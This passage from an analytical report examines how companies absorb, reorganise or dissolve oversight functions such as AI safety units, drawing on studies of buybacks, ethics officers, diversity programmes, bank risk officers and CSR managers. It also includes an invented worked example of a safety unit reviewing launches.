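Abbott's theory implies that firms will absorb routine tests first and that specialists will keep unusual cases longer, provided managers can tell which cases are unusual. It also implies that professions with legal protection will be better able to keep their work than those without it. AI safety researchers have no licence comparable to a doctor's, so an engineering manager can take over their work without anyone's permission.

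### Six predictions

| Prediction | Theory that makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where nobody can measure results, new units keep replacing old ones | Decoupling theory | Units with measurable results change just as often |
| 2. Units appear when outside pressure rises, and lose authority when it falls or launch pressure grows | Dependence on outside resources | Authority stays the same as pressures change |
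| 3. Titles and public commitments outlast the power to delay a launch | Formal co-optation, decoupling theory | Titles and power disappear together |
| 4. If absorption is real integration, line teams hold written duties, budget and measures, and quality holds | Design for coordination | Teams have all three and quality still falls |
| 5. Visibility falls whether or not absorption is sincere | All of them, since a named team disappears | The firm publishes as much as it did before |
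| 6. Functions anchored in law or outside reporting survive better | Dependence on outside resources, Abbott's theory of professions | Firms close them as readily as voluntary units |

Tolbert and Zucker also make the first prediction, but for a slightly different reason than the perpetual-reform explanation gives. They argue that when nobody can easily show what a structure achieves, firms are likely to replace it with a newer one that promises the same, at least if the change costs little. They also note that some novel units last only as long as the person who heads them. If a safety unit closes a month after its founder leaves, the closure may have little to do with how hard its results were to measure.

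They also warn that rival theories often predict the same outcome through different mechanisms, so it is very hard to tell which mechanism was at work. The timing of changes can help. Suppose a company reorganises its safety staff four times in five years. If the changes come soon after new laws, lost contracts and competitors' launches, outside dependence is the better explanation. If they also come in quiet years, and each new structure resembles one that other firms have just adopted, the first prediction fits better.

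To test the third prediction, an investigator would also need to know when the unit lost its power to delay launches and when it lost its name. Only the second date is likely to be public. A long interval between them would support formal co-optation or decoupling. If the unit lost both on the same day, the company was at least open about what it was doing.

The fifth prediction can't help us tell the theories apart, but it matters in practice because outsiders lose their main source of information when they most need to check whether the work continues.

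Tolbert and Zucker's research offers a way to test the sixth prediction. They compared how civil service reform spread in states that required it by law and states that did not. A similar study inside one company would follow a legally required compliance office and a voluntary safety team through a round of cost-cutting. Survival alone would prove little, though, because a law protects only what it specifies. If it requires a compliance officer but gives the officer no power over launches, the company can keep the officer and take away any such power, and then the third and sixth predictions would both be right.

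### A worked example

This company and its numbers are invented. An AI developer has a safety unit of 40 people who review 20 launches a year, which is two person-years per launch. Five of the 20 models have a serious fault when they reach review. The unit finds four of the faults and delays those launches until engineers have fixed them. It misses the fifth, which reaches users. The company then considers three ways of reorganising the unit.

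| Arrangement | Reviews done | Launches delayed | Who sets reviewers' pay | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | 20 | 4 | Head of safety | 40 staff and a named head |
| Moved under the head of product | 20 | 3 | Head of product | 40 staff and a named head |
| Split into four subject groups | 80 partial reviews | 2 | Four research leaders | Four small groups, if the company names them |
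| Dissolved into 20 product teams | 20 | 1 | 20 product managers | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |

An outsider can see almost no change after the move. The same people do the same reviews under the same name, but their new boss has a sales target and overrules one objection to meet it.

After the split, each group of ten reviews every launch for its own subject. The company can truthfully announce that it now conducts four times as many reviews, although the reviewers work no more hours in total. Two of the four faults had shown up only as moderate concerns in several subjects, and the old unit objected because it considered those concerns together. None of the four groups sees enough to object alone, so the company releases both models with their faults.

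When the firm dissolves the unit, it places two reviewers in each product team, and delays fall from four to one. The arguments for and against absorption could each explain this drop, as two versions of the following year show.

| In the year after dissolution | Integration | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews done | 20 | 20 |
| Launches delayed | 1 | 1 |
| Safety staff an outsider can count | 0 | 0 |
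| Serious faults found | 4 | 4 |
| Found faults fixed before release | 4 | 1 |
| Faults that reach users | 1 | 4 |

Under integration, the reviewers sit with the engineers from the start. They find four faults, and the engineers fix three without delaying a launch. Fixing the fourth takes longer and delays a launch. Under decoupling, the reviewers find the same four faults, but managers delay one launch and release the other three models with their faults unfixed. In both cases, the reviewers miss a fifth fault.

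### Telling integration from decoupling

The two versions have the same number of reviews and delays and the same size of visible team, which are the figures a company is most likely to publish. They differ in what happened to each fault after someone found it. An investigator would want a list of serious findings that shows the date of each, who decided what to do about it, and whether engineers fixed it before release.

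Counting the faults that reach users also works, if they are discovered quickly. Suppose each of the 20 launches has a 5% chance of carrying a serious fault to users, an average of one a year, as under the old unit. The chance of four or more in a year is about 1.6%, so four would be a strong sign that something had got worse. This method fails for rare disasters. For those, an assessor could give the teams a test model with a known dangerous ability hidden in it and see whether they find it and what they do next. That would also reveal means–ends decoupling, which the list of findings can't.

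Written duties, budgets and measures are useful because an investigator can check them within weeks of the change. If the 40 former reviewers now spend three-quarters of their time building product features, the company has the equivalent of ten full-time reviewers, down from 40. Some of that loss might be harmless if better software has replaced manual work, but the company should be able to show the software. A job description that mentions safety is much weaker evidence, because decoupling theory predicts good paperwork whether or not the review work continues.

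The most informative event is an objection shortly before an important launch, because it shows whether the reviewer can appeal to someone outside the product team and whether that person can hold the launch while investigating. A year without such objections could mean either that teams fix everything early or that reviewers have learned to keep quiet. Confidential interviews with the reviewers might show which.

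All of these comparisons need figures from before the reorganisation, because the old unit may itself have been decoupled. If its reviewers had found four faults a year and managers had ignored three of them, dissolving it would have removed very little protection. An investigator who looked only at the new arrangement would blame the reorganisation for a failure that came before it.

The answer may also differ between tasks within one company, so an investigator should list the old unit's tasks and trace each one, starting with those that required someone to say no.

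## Statistical studies of oversight functions in large firms

One company's history is rarely enough to tell a general pattern from chance, so testing several of the six predictions requires data from many firms. Researchers have used data on promises, job titles and salaries at large American firms to test whether firms use the structures they adopt and whether those structures change results. These data predate today's AI developers. They also mostly cover firms adding oversight, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a firm removes it.

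### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not make

The gap between policy and practice is easiest to measure when the policy contains a number. In a share buyback, a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. The board approves a plan that says how many shares the company may buy but sets no dates, and managers can buy few or none. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied these plans at 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Shareholders were then pressing managers to show that they would not waste the company's money, and announcing a buyback was a popular response. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

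Westphal and Zajac found that, in an average year, a company bought 9% of the shares it could have bought under its plan. At that pace, it would have bought less than half of the announced shares after five years.

Westphal and Zajac expected the largest gaps between announced and actual buybacks at companies whose chief executive dominated the board, because a buyback uses cash that managers could otherwise spend as they like. Their index of the chief executive's power combined the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', how many directors had joined since the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies whose chief executive scored one unit higher on this index, roughly a typical difference between companies, bought back 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year. That is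 a small difference against an average of 9%, although Westphal and Zajac describe power as a strong predictor.

Contact with other companies mattered more. Suppose two companies each share directors with other firms that have buyback plans. If the first company's contacts bought all the shares they had announced and the second's bought none, the second company would buy about 2 percentage points less a year than the first, or over 3 points less if its chief executive was unusually powerful. Companies that had earlier left executive pay plans unused also bought less. Managers seem to learn, from their own experience and from other boards, that they can announce a policy without carrying it out.

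Companies can have good reasons not to buy back shares under a buyback plan. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and they argue that surprises such as a lawsuit or a price war should be unrelated to who controls the board, which is plausible for most surprises. A more serious limit is that a buyback plan only authorizes spending, while an oversight unit has staff who can complain when managers ignore them.

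Westphal and Zajac had earlier studied long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) found that in 54% of cases, the company adopted a plan but granted nothing under it. This was more common at firms with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later ones may have mainly wanted to look respectable. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998) followed over 400 corporations for ten years and found that unused plans could still please shareholders and deter more substantial reforms. If safety units work the same way, a powerless unit could be worse than none, because it would relieve the pressure to create one with authority.

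### Ethics programmes and the officers who run them

Ethics programmes are closer to the oversight functions that AI developers set up. Some parts of a programme are easy to decouple from everyday work, while others are built into it. A company can send every employee a code of conduct and carry on as before, but managers will find ethics harder to ignore if their bonuses depend on it. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) used a survey and archival records to study why companies choose each kind. The results generally supported the view that outside pressure encourages the parts that are easy to decouple, while commitment from top managers encourages both kinds.

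This makes a visible ethics programme hard to interpret, because a committed company and one only responding to pressure can both have the code and the training. They differ in less visible parts, such as appraisals. Similarly, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999) found that a company's environment had more influence on how much its programme covered, while management's commitment had more influence on how the programme tried to control behaviour.

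Weaver, Treviño and Cochran surveyed the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American corporations, for *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*. They concluded that the vast majority had committed to the "lower cost, possibly more symbolic side of ethics activity". Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics* reports that 254 companies replied and that 98% of them had at least some element of an ethics programme. The survey could overstate how common ethics programmes were, because about three-quarters of the companies did not reply, and those without programmes may have been less willing to answer. Companies also described their own programmes, which probably made the programmes look more serious than they were.

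Ethics and compliance officers became common in American companies between 1990 and 2008. *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (Chandler, 2014) found that the timing of firms' decisions to create the post depended on events that affected many companies at once, while the resources they then gave it depended on narrower events that affected the individual firm. David Chandler's dissertation, *Organizations and ethics* (2011), calls this pattern "conformity in adoption, but variance in implementation".

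A scandal at one AI developer might thus lead several competitors to appoint a head of safety, while only the developer that had the scandal gives its appointee a large staff. This fits the prediction that units appear when outside pressure rises. It also suggests that firms create posts in response to general pressure but fund them substantially when they are under pressure themselves.

Chandler (2015), in *Why Institutions Matter*, then compared these officers' resources with the number of ethics violations that people reported at their firms. Firms with moderately resourced officers had the most reports, while those with poorly resourced or well-resourced officers had few. Chandler's explanation is that people behave well at firms with well-resourced officers, whereas people at firms with token officers don't expect a complaint to achieve anything. A moderate commitment raises expectations,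 so more people come forward.

The curve fits this explanation, though counts of reports cannot show how many violations went unreported. If the explanation is right, a company that cuts a moderately resourced office down to a token one may get fewer complaints and present the drop as an improvement.

### Making someone responsible for diversity

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested whether a goal needs its own staff, the central claim in the dispute over absorption. They examined which corporate programmes had increased the share of women and black people in management. They suspected that line managers would neglect diversity if it was "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", because they also have production quotas and financial targets to meet.

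The study combined two sources of data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers' annual reports to the federal government gave the race and sex of managers, and interviews with personnel managers established when each workplace had started or stopped seven kinds of programme. Three of the programmes made someone responsible for progress: an affirmative action plan with annual goals, a committee drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff. Two others, training and performance reviews that included diversity, were meant to change how individual managers behaved. The last two, networking and mentoring, were meant to reduce the isolation of women and minority employees.

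The table gives the change in the odds that a manager came from each group while a programme was in place. The odds are the share of managers who belong to the group divided by the share who do not. For small groups, a 10% rise in the odds is close to a 10% rise in the share.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
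| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were associated with gains for all three groups, and the absolute changes were small. In a typical workplace that appointed diversity staff, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, and the share who were white women rose from 15.7% to 17.1%.

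Of the seven programmes, the evaluations are the closest to absorption, because they make the goal part of a line manager's job. Their results were mixed, but better where someone was also responsible for diversity. Kalev and colleagues' estimates imply that evaluations raised the odds for white women by about 10% at workplaces with a plan, a committee or diversity staff, and produced no clear gain elsewhere. Mentoring raised the odds for black women by about 35% at workplaces with one of these arrangements, again with no clear gain elsewhere. Safety targets for line teams may therefore work better if the company also keeps a group that monitors progress. This group may not need to be a separate department, since the committees' members came from different parts of the firm.

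The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as industry or a long-standing commitment to diversity, cannot explain the results. But if a new chief executive appointed diversity staff and also promoted more women for other reasons, the researchers would wrongly attribute those promotions to the staff. Some personnel managers were recalling events from decades earlier, although the findings held when the researchers used only data from 1990 onward. The government reports put nearly all managers in one category, so they cannot show whether anyone reached the top ranks.

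Unlike many safety staff, diversity staff have results that are easy to count, and they rarely need to stop a product launch. The study therefore supports making someone responsible for a goal more strongly than it supports giving that person a veto.

### Risk managers at American banks

Banks offer a closer comparison because their risk managers are supposed to restrain people who make money by taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of this function at 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. The index covers 1994 to 2009 and combines six facts from company filings:

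- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

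Ellul and Yerramilli used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to set the index's weights, so they did not have to decide which fact mattered most. They compared the index with tail risk, the size of a bank's rare, large losses. To measure tail risk, they averaged the fall in a bank's share price over its worst 5% of trading days each year. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day.

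Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk about 11% lower. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with tail risk 5% to 13% lower in the following year, depending on the method. The 13% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time. For the average bank, this range would correspond to a loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day, instead of 4.7%.

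The benefit was hard for investors to see in advance. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions had higher share returns during the crisis, but they found no such link in other years. A chief executive who strengthened the risk office in 2003 could therefore expect little effect on share returns until 2007. These banks also had higher profits relative to assets in ordinary years, though the link was stronger in the crisis.

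In a 2010 draft of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with a high index held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). In the later version, neither difference was statistically significant once they adjusted for the disproportionate size of the very largest banks. The results for tail risk and bad loans held after this adjustment. It is therefore unclear from these data how stronger risk functions limited losses, and avoiding the most notorious products may not have been the main way.

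A risk manager's pay may be a useful sign of their influence. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who looked at the risk manager's share of the combined pay of a lender's five highest-paid executives. Borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages issued by lenders where this share was larger.

### Chief risk officers and new derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that large American banks increased their use of new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. Regulators had encouraged such appointments as a way to control risk, and some of these derivatives later contributed to the financial crisis.

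They propose two mechanisms. The first is that risk officers brought their profession's view of the job. Many thought a bank should earn as much as possible for the risk it was allowed to take, rather than take less risk, and new derivatives looked like a good tool for this. The second, which they call organisational licensing, is that other managers felt less need to restrain themselves once a specialist was in charge of risk. Data on appointments and derivatives can show that greater use of derivatives followed the appointments, but they give only indirect evidence of what the managers were thinking.

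The licensing effect supports the worry that a separate safety team makes everyone else less careful. Kalev and colleagues, however, found that diversity improved where someone had primary responsibility for it. The results may differ because traders had large bonuses at stake and could treat the risk officer's presence as permission to take risks, whereas few managers earn more by failing to promote women.

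The banking studies can both be right because they measure different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied the appointment of a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index depends heavily on the officer's rank and pay. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, which count each bank once a year, banks had a chief risk officer in 81% of cases, but that officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only 21% of all cases. About three-quarters of the time, then, a bank's chief risk officer was not in the top five. Ordinary appointments could have encouraged risk-taking even if the minority of senior risk officers reduced it.

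The outcomes also differ. A bank can trade more derivatives and still lose less in a crisis if it lends more carefully or uses some of the contracts to offset its other risks. This is consistent with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions.

The appointments also may not have caused the trading. A bank that planned to expand into new derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. The derivatives would then follow the appointment even if the officer had opposed them all. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know what the bank had planned before the appointment.

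### Firms choose their own structures

Selection bias affects all of these studies. Nobody assigns risk offices to companies at random, so companies that have one differ from those that don't in other ways. These differences can make an oversight function look better or worse than it is.

Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them cautious and half aggressive. In a crisis, a cautious bank loses 2% of its value and an aggressive one loses 6%. If 40 of the cautious banks have a strong risk office, but only 10 of the aggressive ones do, then banks with a strong office lose 2.8% on average and the others lose 5.2%. The offices look very effective even though they didn't reduce any bank's losses.

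Now suppose that aggressive banks are more likely to think they need a risk office, so 40 of them have one, compared with 10 cautious banks. This time, each office reduces its bank's loss by one percentage point. Banks with an office still lose 4.2% on average, against 2.8% for the rest, so the offices appear to increase losses.

Studies have linked greater risk to both stronger and weaker oversight. *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management* reports that companies were more likely to start a company-wide risk programme if they had more debt, more volatile earnings and worse share performance. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with less capital and at banks where the chief executive's pay rewarded volatility. But banks that had suffered large losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions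 over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This is consistent with a lasting difference in culture, in which aggressive banks take more risk and give their risk managers less power.

*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) adds that a bank's risk function seems to depend on how the bank is governed as a whole. A strong board might insist on a powerful risk officer and also reject reckless plans itself. If the bank dissolved the risk office but kept the board, it might lose less protection than expected from the statistics.

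Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not the effect of changes that happen together, such as when a frightened board sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this further and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their result. They still consider it very difficult to separate the effect of these changes from that of the oversight function.

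These findings are also harder to apply to safety units because the firms were mostly building up oversight. Kalev and colleagues found that employers rarely discontinued a programme, and the average score on the bank index rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009. Closing a unit may not simply reverse the effect of opening one. Product teams might keep the habits and tools they got from the unit, so little would change for several years. The firm might also lose experienced people it can't easily replace, and be worse off than if it had never had the unit.

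### A title is easier to count than authority

Researchers who study hundreds of firms need facts that appear in filings or that a personnel manager can confirm by telephone, such as job titles. In 1994, 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. After that, researchers could no longer use the title to tell well-controlled banks from reckless ones, and had to look for differences in the officer's rank or pay, or in the board.

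Titles can also hide a reorganisation. Chandler (2018) notes in *Strategic CSR* that firms used to have separate ethics officers and compliance officers, and that the ethics and compliance officer was partly an attempt to combine the two jobs. A database of titles would record a new post at a firm that made this change, but it might not show that one person now did the work of two, or that the combined job kept the priorities of only one of the original jobs.

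Some of the pay figures are estimates. American companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, so when the chief risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a salary just below the fifth. At banks with no chief risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where it was available. They point out that these choices make weak risk functions look stronger than they were, which should make any benefit of a strong one harder to detect. They also report that their results grew stronger when they used zero for banks with no chief risk officer.

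None of these measures records whether an oversight officer has ever refused to approve something without being overruled. Two banks could have risk officers with the same title, rank and salary, even though one can stop a trade and the other can only write a memo about it. The difference would appear in records of disputed decisions, which companies seldom publish, or in accounts from people involved in those decisions.

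## Interviews with corporate responsibility and compliance managers

Interviews can show where a unit's work goes after the unit shrinks, which data on job titles and pay cannot. Researchers have interviewed at length both corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers, who handle a company's effects on workers, communities and the environment, and ethics and compliance officers, who try to keep employees within the law and the company's own rules. The interviews with CSR managers provide the strongest evidence that a shrinking department can be a sign of success.

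### Managers who want to become unnecessary

*Reconsidering the 'Symmetry' Between Institutionalization and Professionalization* (Risi and Wickert, 2017) draws on 85 interviews from 2012 to 2014 at large multinationals in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 67 were with CSR managers and 18 were with people in related jobs, such as corporate communications. In 24 cases, the researchers interviewed someone again about a year later to ask what had changed.

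Risi and Wickert found that corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers gained power only at first as CSR became established. Once other departments had accepted CSR, some of the managers who had introduced it lost staff, money and access to top executives. Managers often said they wanted this outcome, and one told the researchers, "Our mission is fulfilled if we are no longer needed." Scholars had generally assumed that a profession gains power as its cause becomes established.

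The decline starts when CSR managers teach purchasing, personnel and accounting staff what CSR requires of them, so that these departments can handle it alone. As Abbott's theory of professions would suggest, CSR managers can lose a task by explaining it well. One manager had started auditing the energy used in the company's buildings, and the real estate department later took over the audits. At another company, the chief financial officer now has to sign the environmental data.

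CSR managers also matter less as initiators over time. A company new to CSR needs a generalist who can persuade every department to start. Later it needs technical knowledge, which specialists in each department are more likely to have. A construction company increased its CSR budget and staff until 2014, then cut both as it moved from introducing new practices to reporting on them. A utility cut its CSR staff from nine to six, although its CSR programme was still advancing by the researchers' measure.

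As CSR managers lose influence over CSR, other departments gain it, which Risi and Wickert call the compensation effect. A smaller CSR department therefore doesn't necessarily mean less work on CSR. At one company that halved its CSR department, operations staff began gathering the performance data, the personnel department ran the awareness campaigns, and financial analysts took responsibility for CSR in the investment business.

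Managers can slow their decline by finding problems that nobody else in the company understands yet. At a retail company, two CSR employees moved to marketing during company-wide budget cuts, but their manager still won two new posts, one for hazardous chemicals in textiles and one for data privacy. An engineering company raised its CSR budget by 10% after its CSR managers took up new issues such as supply chain conditions.

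The size of a CSR department is therefore hard to interpret. A large one may belong to a company that has just started working on CSR, or to one that faces new problems. Risi and Wickert add that it could even be a cheap way to impress outsiders and avoid more costly changes. They advise researchers to reconsider using a department's size and budget to measure how far a company has put CSR into practice.

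### Three stages at seven Swiss financial companies

In *Coordinated Enactment*, Risi, Wickert and Ramus (2022) examined the work between departments more closely. They studied seven Swiss banks and insurers through 34 interviews and 118 documents, and described three stages, each with two courses of action.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who coordinates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | The CSR department sets the aims and scope ("centralizing") | The CSR department wins allies among top managers and other departments ("coalescing") |
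| Intermediate | Other departments carry out the CSR strategy with their own staff ("decentralizing") | The CSR department steers them and checks that their work fits the strategy ("orchestrating") |
| Mature | Other departments adapt CSR to their own needs ("tailoring") | The CSR department gives advice when asked and looks out for new issues ("consulting") |

A company moves to the next stage when the departments involved have mastered the current one. In the intermediate stage, for example, the other departments have to learn enough to work alone, and the CSR department has to be satisfied that their work matches the company's aims.

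At the intermediate stage, the CSR department still monitors the other departments by collecting information from them, and it can step in when their work departs from the strategy. At the mature stage, it mostly waits for them to consult it. That may be fine for office energy use, but a safety unit in the same position would review only the models that product teams chose to show it.

The staffing figures don't show departments vanishing as clearly as the model suggests. One bank moved from the nascent to the intermediate stage while its CSR team grew from one person to two. At a larger bank that reached the mature stage, a manager said in 2014 that the team had stayed the same size and relied more on staff elsewhere. The clearest reduction was at a small bank already in the mature stage. Risi and colleagues describe a 50% staff cut there, but this seems to mean that one manager went half-time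 and people in the business areas took over the other half of the job.

That manager also doubted that a successful unit ever disappears completely, because "you always need someone to coordinate and think about the next step". The study therefore supports giving the daily work to other departments more than it supports closing the unit.

The study contains some of the evidence needed to distinguish integration from decoupling. An internal document from the larger bank assigned CSR funding to each department's budget according to that department's responsibilities. At the small bank, analysts and portfolio managers discussed environmental and social ratings in regular meetings and used them in investment decisions.

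However, the two studies share two researchers, overlap in time, and contain several nearly identical quotations, so they are not independent. The company in the 2017 study that halved its CSR department was probably the small bank with the half-time manager.

### How far the interviews support the conclusion

These studies provide stronger evidence that some CSR managers lost resources than that CSR succeeded. Risi and Wickert worried that managers would hide their decline, so they asked for figures on staff, budgets and access to executives. They judged the progress of CSR by the practices a company had adopted, in six phases that run from working out what CSR might mean to continually revising the strategy. Publishing a first CSR report marks the fifth phase, whatever the report says about emissions or suppliers' workers. Neither study measured such outcomes, so a company could reach the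 last phase even if its practices weren't achieving their aims (means–ends decoupling).

The people interviewed were also judging their own success. A manager whose department has lost half its staff may prefer to say that the job is done than that the company lost interest, though some managers who say this may be right. The researchers in the Swiss study also interviewed staff in departments such as investment and marketing, which is a useful check, but many of these people had taken over CSR work and so had a stake in the answer too.

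The interviews also cannot show how often departments shrink because they succeeded. For the follow-up interviews, Risi and Wickert chose people whose earlier statements suggested that their role was changing and their influence might be shrinking. This is a sensible way to study how decline happens, but it will make decline look common. Earlier research that Risi and colleagues cite found the opposite, that CSR departments were more influential at companies with more mature programmes.

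Inferring success from a smaller department also requires knowing how often departments shrink when programmes are failing. If half of successful programmes and half of failing ones end in cuts, a cut is not evidence of either outcome. The interviews support success as a credible explanation for a smaller department, but not as the likely one.

A year is also too short to tell whether the work lasts, since departments may keep up their new habits for a while without the CSR managers. German and Swiss companies were under strong public pressure over CSR throughout this period, which may have kept the work going after the CSR department shrank.

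### Officers who succeed when nothing happens

Ethics and compliance officers describe a less comfortable position. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, interviewed 40 of them. Most companies had hired these officers to help restore the companies' legitimacy with outsiders, but the officers then struggled to gain their own colleagues' acceptance. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, explains part of the difficulty in Diepenbrock (2017), *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*. When an officer does the job very well, there are no scandals, and it is hard to justify a budget "in the pursuit of having nothing happen".

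The officers therefore worked to win acceptance. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles. Some reported how many employees they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. Den Nieuwenboer points out that more calls could mean the programme is working or that misconduct is rising. Chandler's counts of reported violations have the same ambiguity. Hernández-Cuadra (2024), in *Ethics and Compliance Programs in a Changing Business Paradigm*, notes that Treviño and colleagues also consider the officers' wish to stay on good personal terms with coworkers, who might otherwise oppose them.

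Such tactics may get an officer into meetings where decisions are still open. But an officer who depends on colleagues' goodwill has a reason to save objections for the worst cases. *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, a later study by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, found that coworkers see ethics and compliance officers as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return.

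### Supporting tasks and blocking tasks

The two groups differ partly because their work affects line managers differently. A supporting task helps a line team do something it wants to do, or at least does not mind doing, while a blocking task may delay or stop something the team wants. The small Swiss bank's analysts had a commercial reason to study sustainability, because clients increasingly wanted sustainable investments. Hernández-Cuadra, who worked in compliance for almost twenty years, describes a blocking task. She warned an outside consultant that a plan to raise profits by changing a financial product's terms went against regulators' recommendations, and was accused of not being intellectually sophisticated enough. If the company had given her job to the people planning the change, probably nobody would have objected.

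CSR managers mostly handed over supporting tasks, such as saving energy, organising a cycling scheme or collecting data. The tasks closest to blocking a decision often went to people who already had a checking role. The larger Swiss bank's risk management division took over the analysis of environmental and social risks, and a chief financial officer had to sign the environmental data. A firm can therefore shrink a unit and keep its checks by moving them to another oversight function, but these cases don't show that a sales team can check its own sales.

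A cause can change once a business adopts it, and departments may take up only the parts that suit them. *An Inconvenient Truth* studied five major Australian corporations from 2005 to 2015 and describes how organisations turn climate change into "business as usual". In LSE Business Review's *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018), the researchers argued that governments need to regulate fossil fuels instead of relying on companies and markets.

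### Which safety tasks resemble each kind

AI safety work includes both kinds. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each type of research helps a company's reputation, helps it meet regulations or makes its products more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, studied how to improve the way models learn from human feedback, a technique first developed for safety that also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 11% covered tests for dangerous abilities, which inform decisions about whether to release a model or keep training it.

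The table applies the distinction to some of their categories.

| Safety task | What a product team gets from it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on human feedback | A more helpful model that offends fewer users | Supporting |
| Making a model reliable on unusual inputs | Fewer failures in use | Mostly supporting |
| Removing a dangerous ability | Less risk of misuse, but a model that can do less | Mixed |
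| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | A possible delay | Blocking |
| Building small examples of deceptive models to study | Little in the near term | Neither |

Product teams have their own reasons to continue the work in the first two rows, so absorbing it is fairly safe. Research on deceptive models rarely stops a launch, so managers have little reason to overrule it, but it is still vulnerable because a team with a deadline has little reason to fund it. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on the topic and did not expect companies' incentives to improve much. Their count leaves out unpublished work and is now over two years old, but the difference in incentives does not depend on the exact shares.

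Publishing test results can also be a blocking task. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from thoroughly studying or publicising results that could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators. A product team that takes over testing might therefore run every test but publish less of what it finds.

A test that helps engineers early on can also become an obstacle as a launch approaches. Engineers can fix a fault found six months before release, and may be glad that someone found it, but the same finding two days before release threatens the launch date. A developer could reasonably give the early testing to the team that trains the model, and leave the final test and the power to hold the release with people who don't report to that team. If it copied the mature stage of the Swiss model instead, the training team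 would decide whether to ask for the final test.

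## Interviews with ethics owners in technology companies

Large technology companies began giving employees responsibility for ethics in the late 2010s, after a series of public scandals. These employees resemble AI safety units more closely than corporate responsibility managers do, because they examine software before release and sometimes want to delay it. Five interview studies, with about 120 participants in total, cover these employees and the product managers they deal with. Most of the ethics employees describe a job with a clear purpose but very little power over products.

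### What an ethics owner does

In corporate jargon, the person who "owns" a project answers for it across departments, even if other people do most of the work. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call people with this responsibility for ethics "ethics owners". They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody.

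One interviewee worked for a company that sells software to other businesses and paid her, in part, to criticise its industry. She gave conference talks, ran workshops for ethics owners from other firms and reviewed her own company's products. She also turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out problematic customers.

Interviewees struggled to say where an ethics owner belonged in the company. Lawyers, policy staff, researchers and content moderators already did related work, and it was unclear whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone who deals with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that companies were treating ethics as whatever they could do but were not yet doing. That leaves little room for demands a company isn't built to meet, such as giving up a profitable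 product.

### Three assumptions that reshape the job

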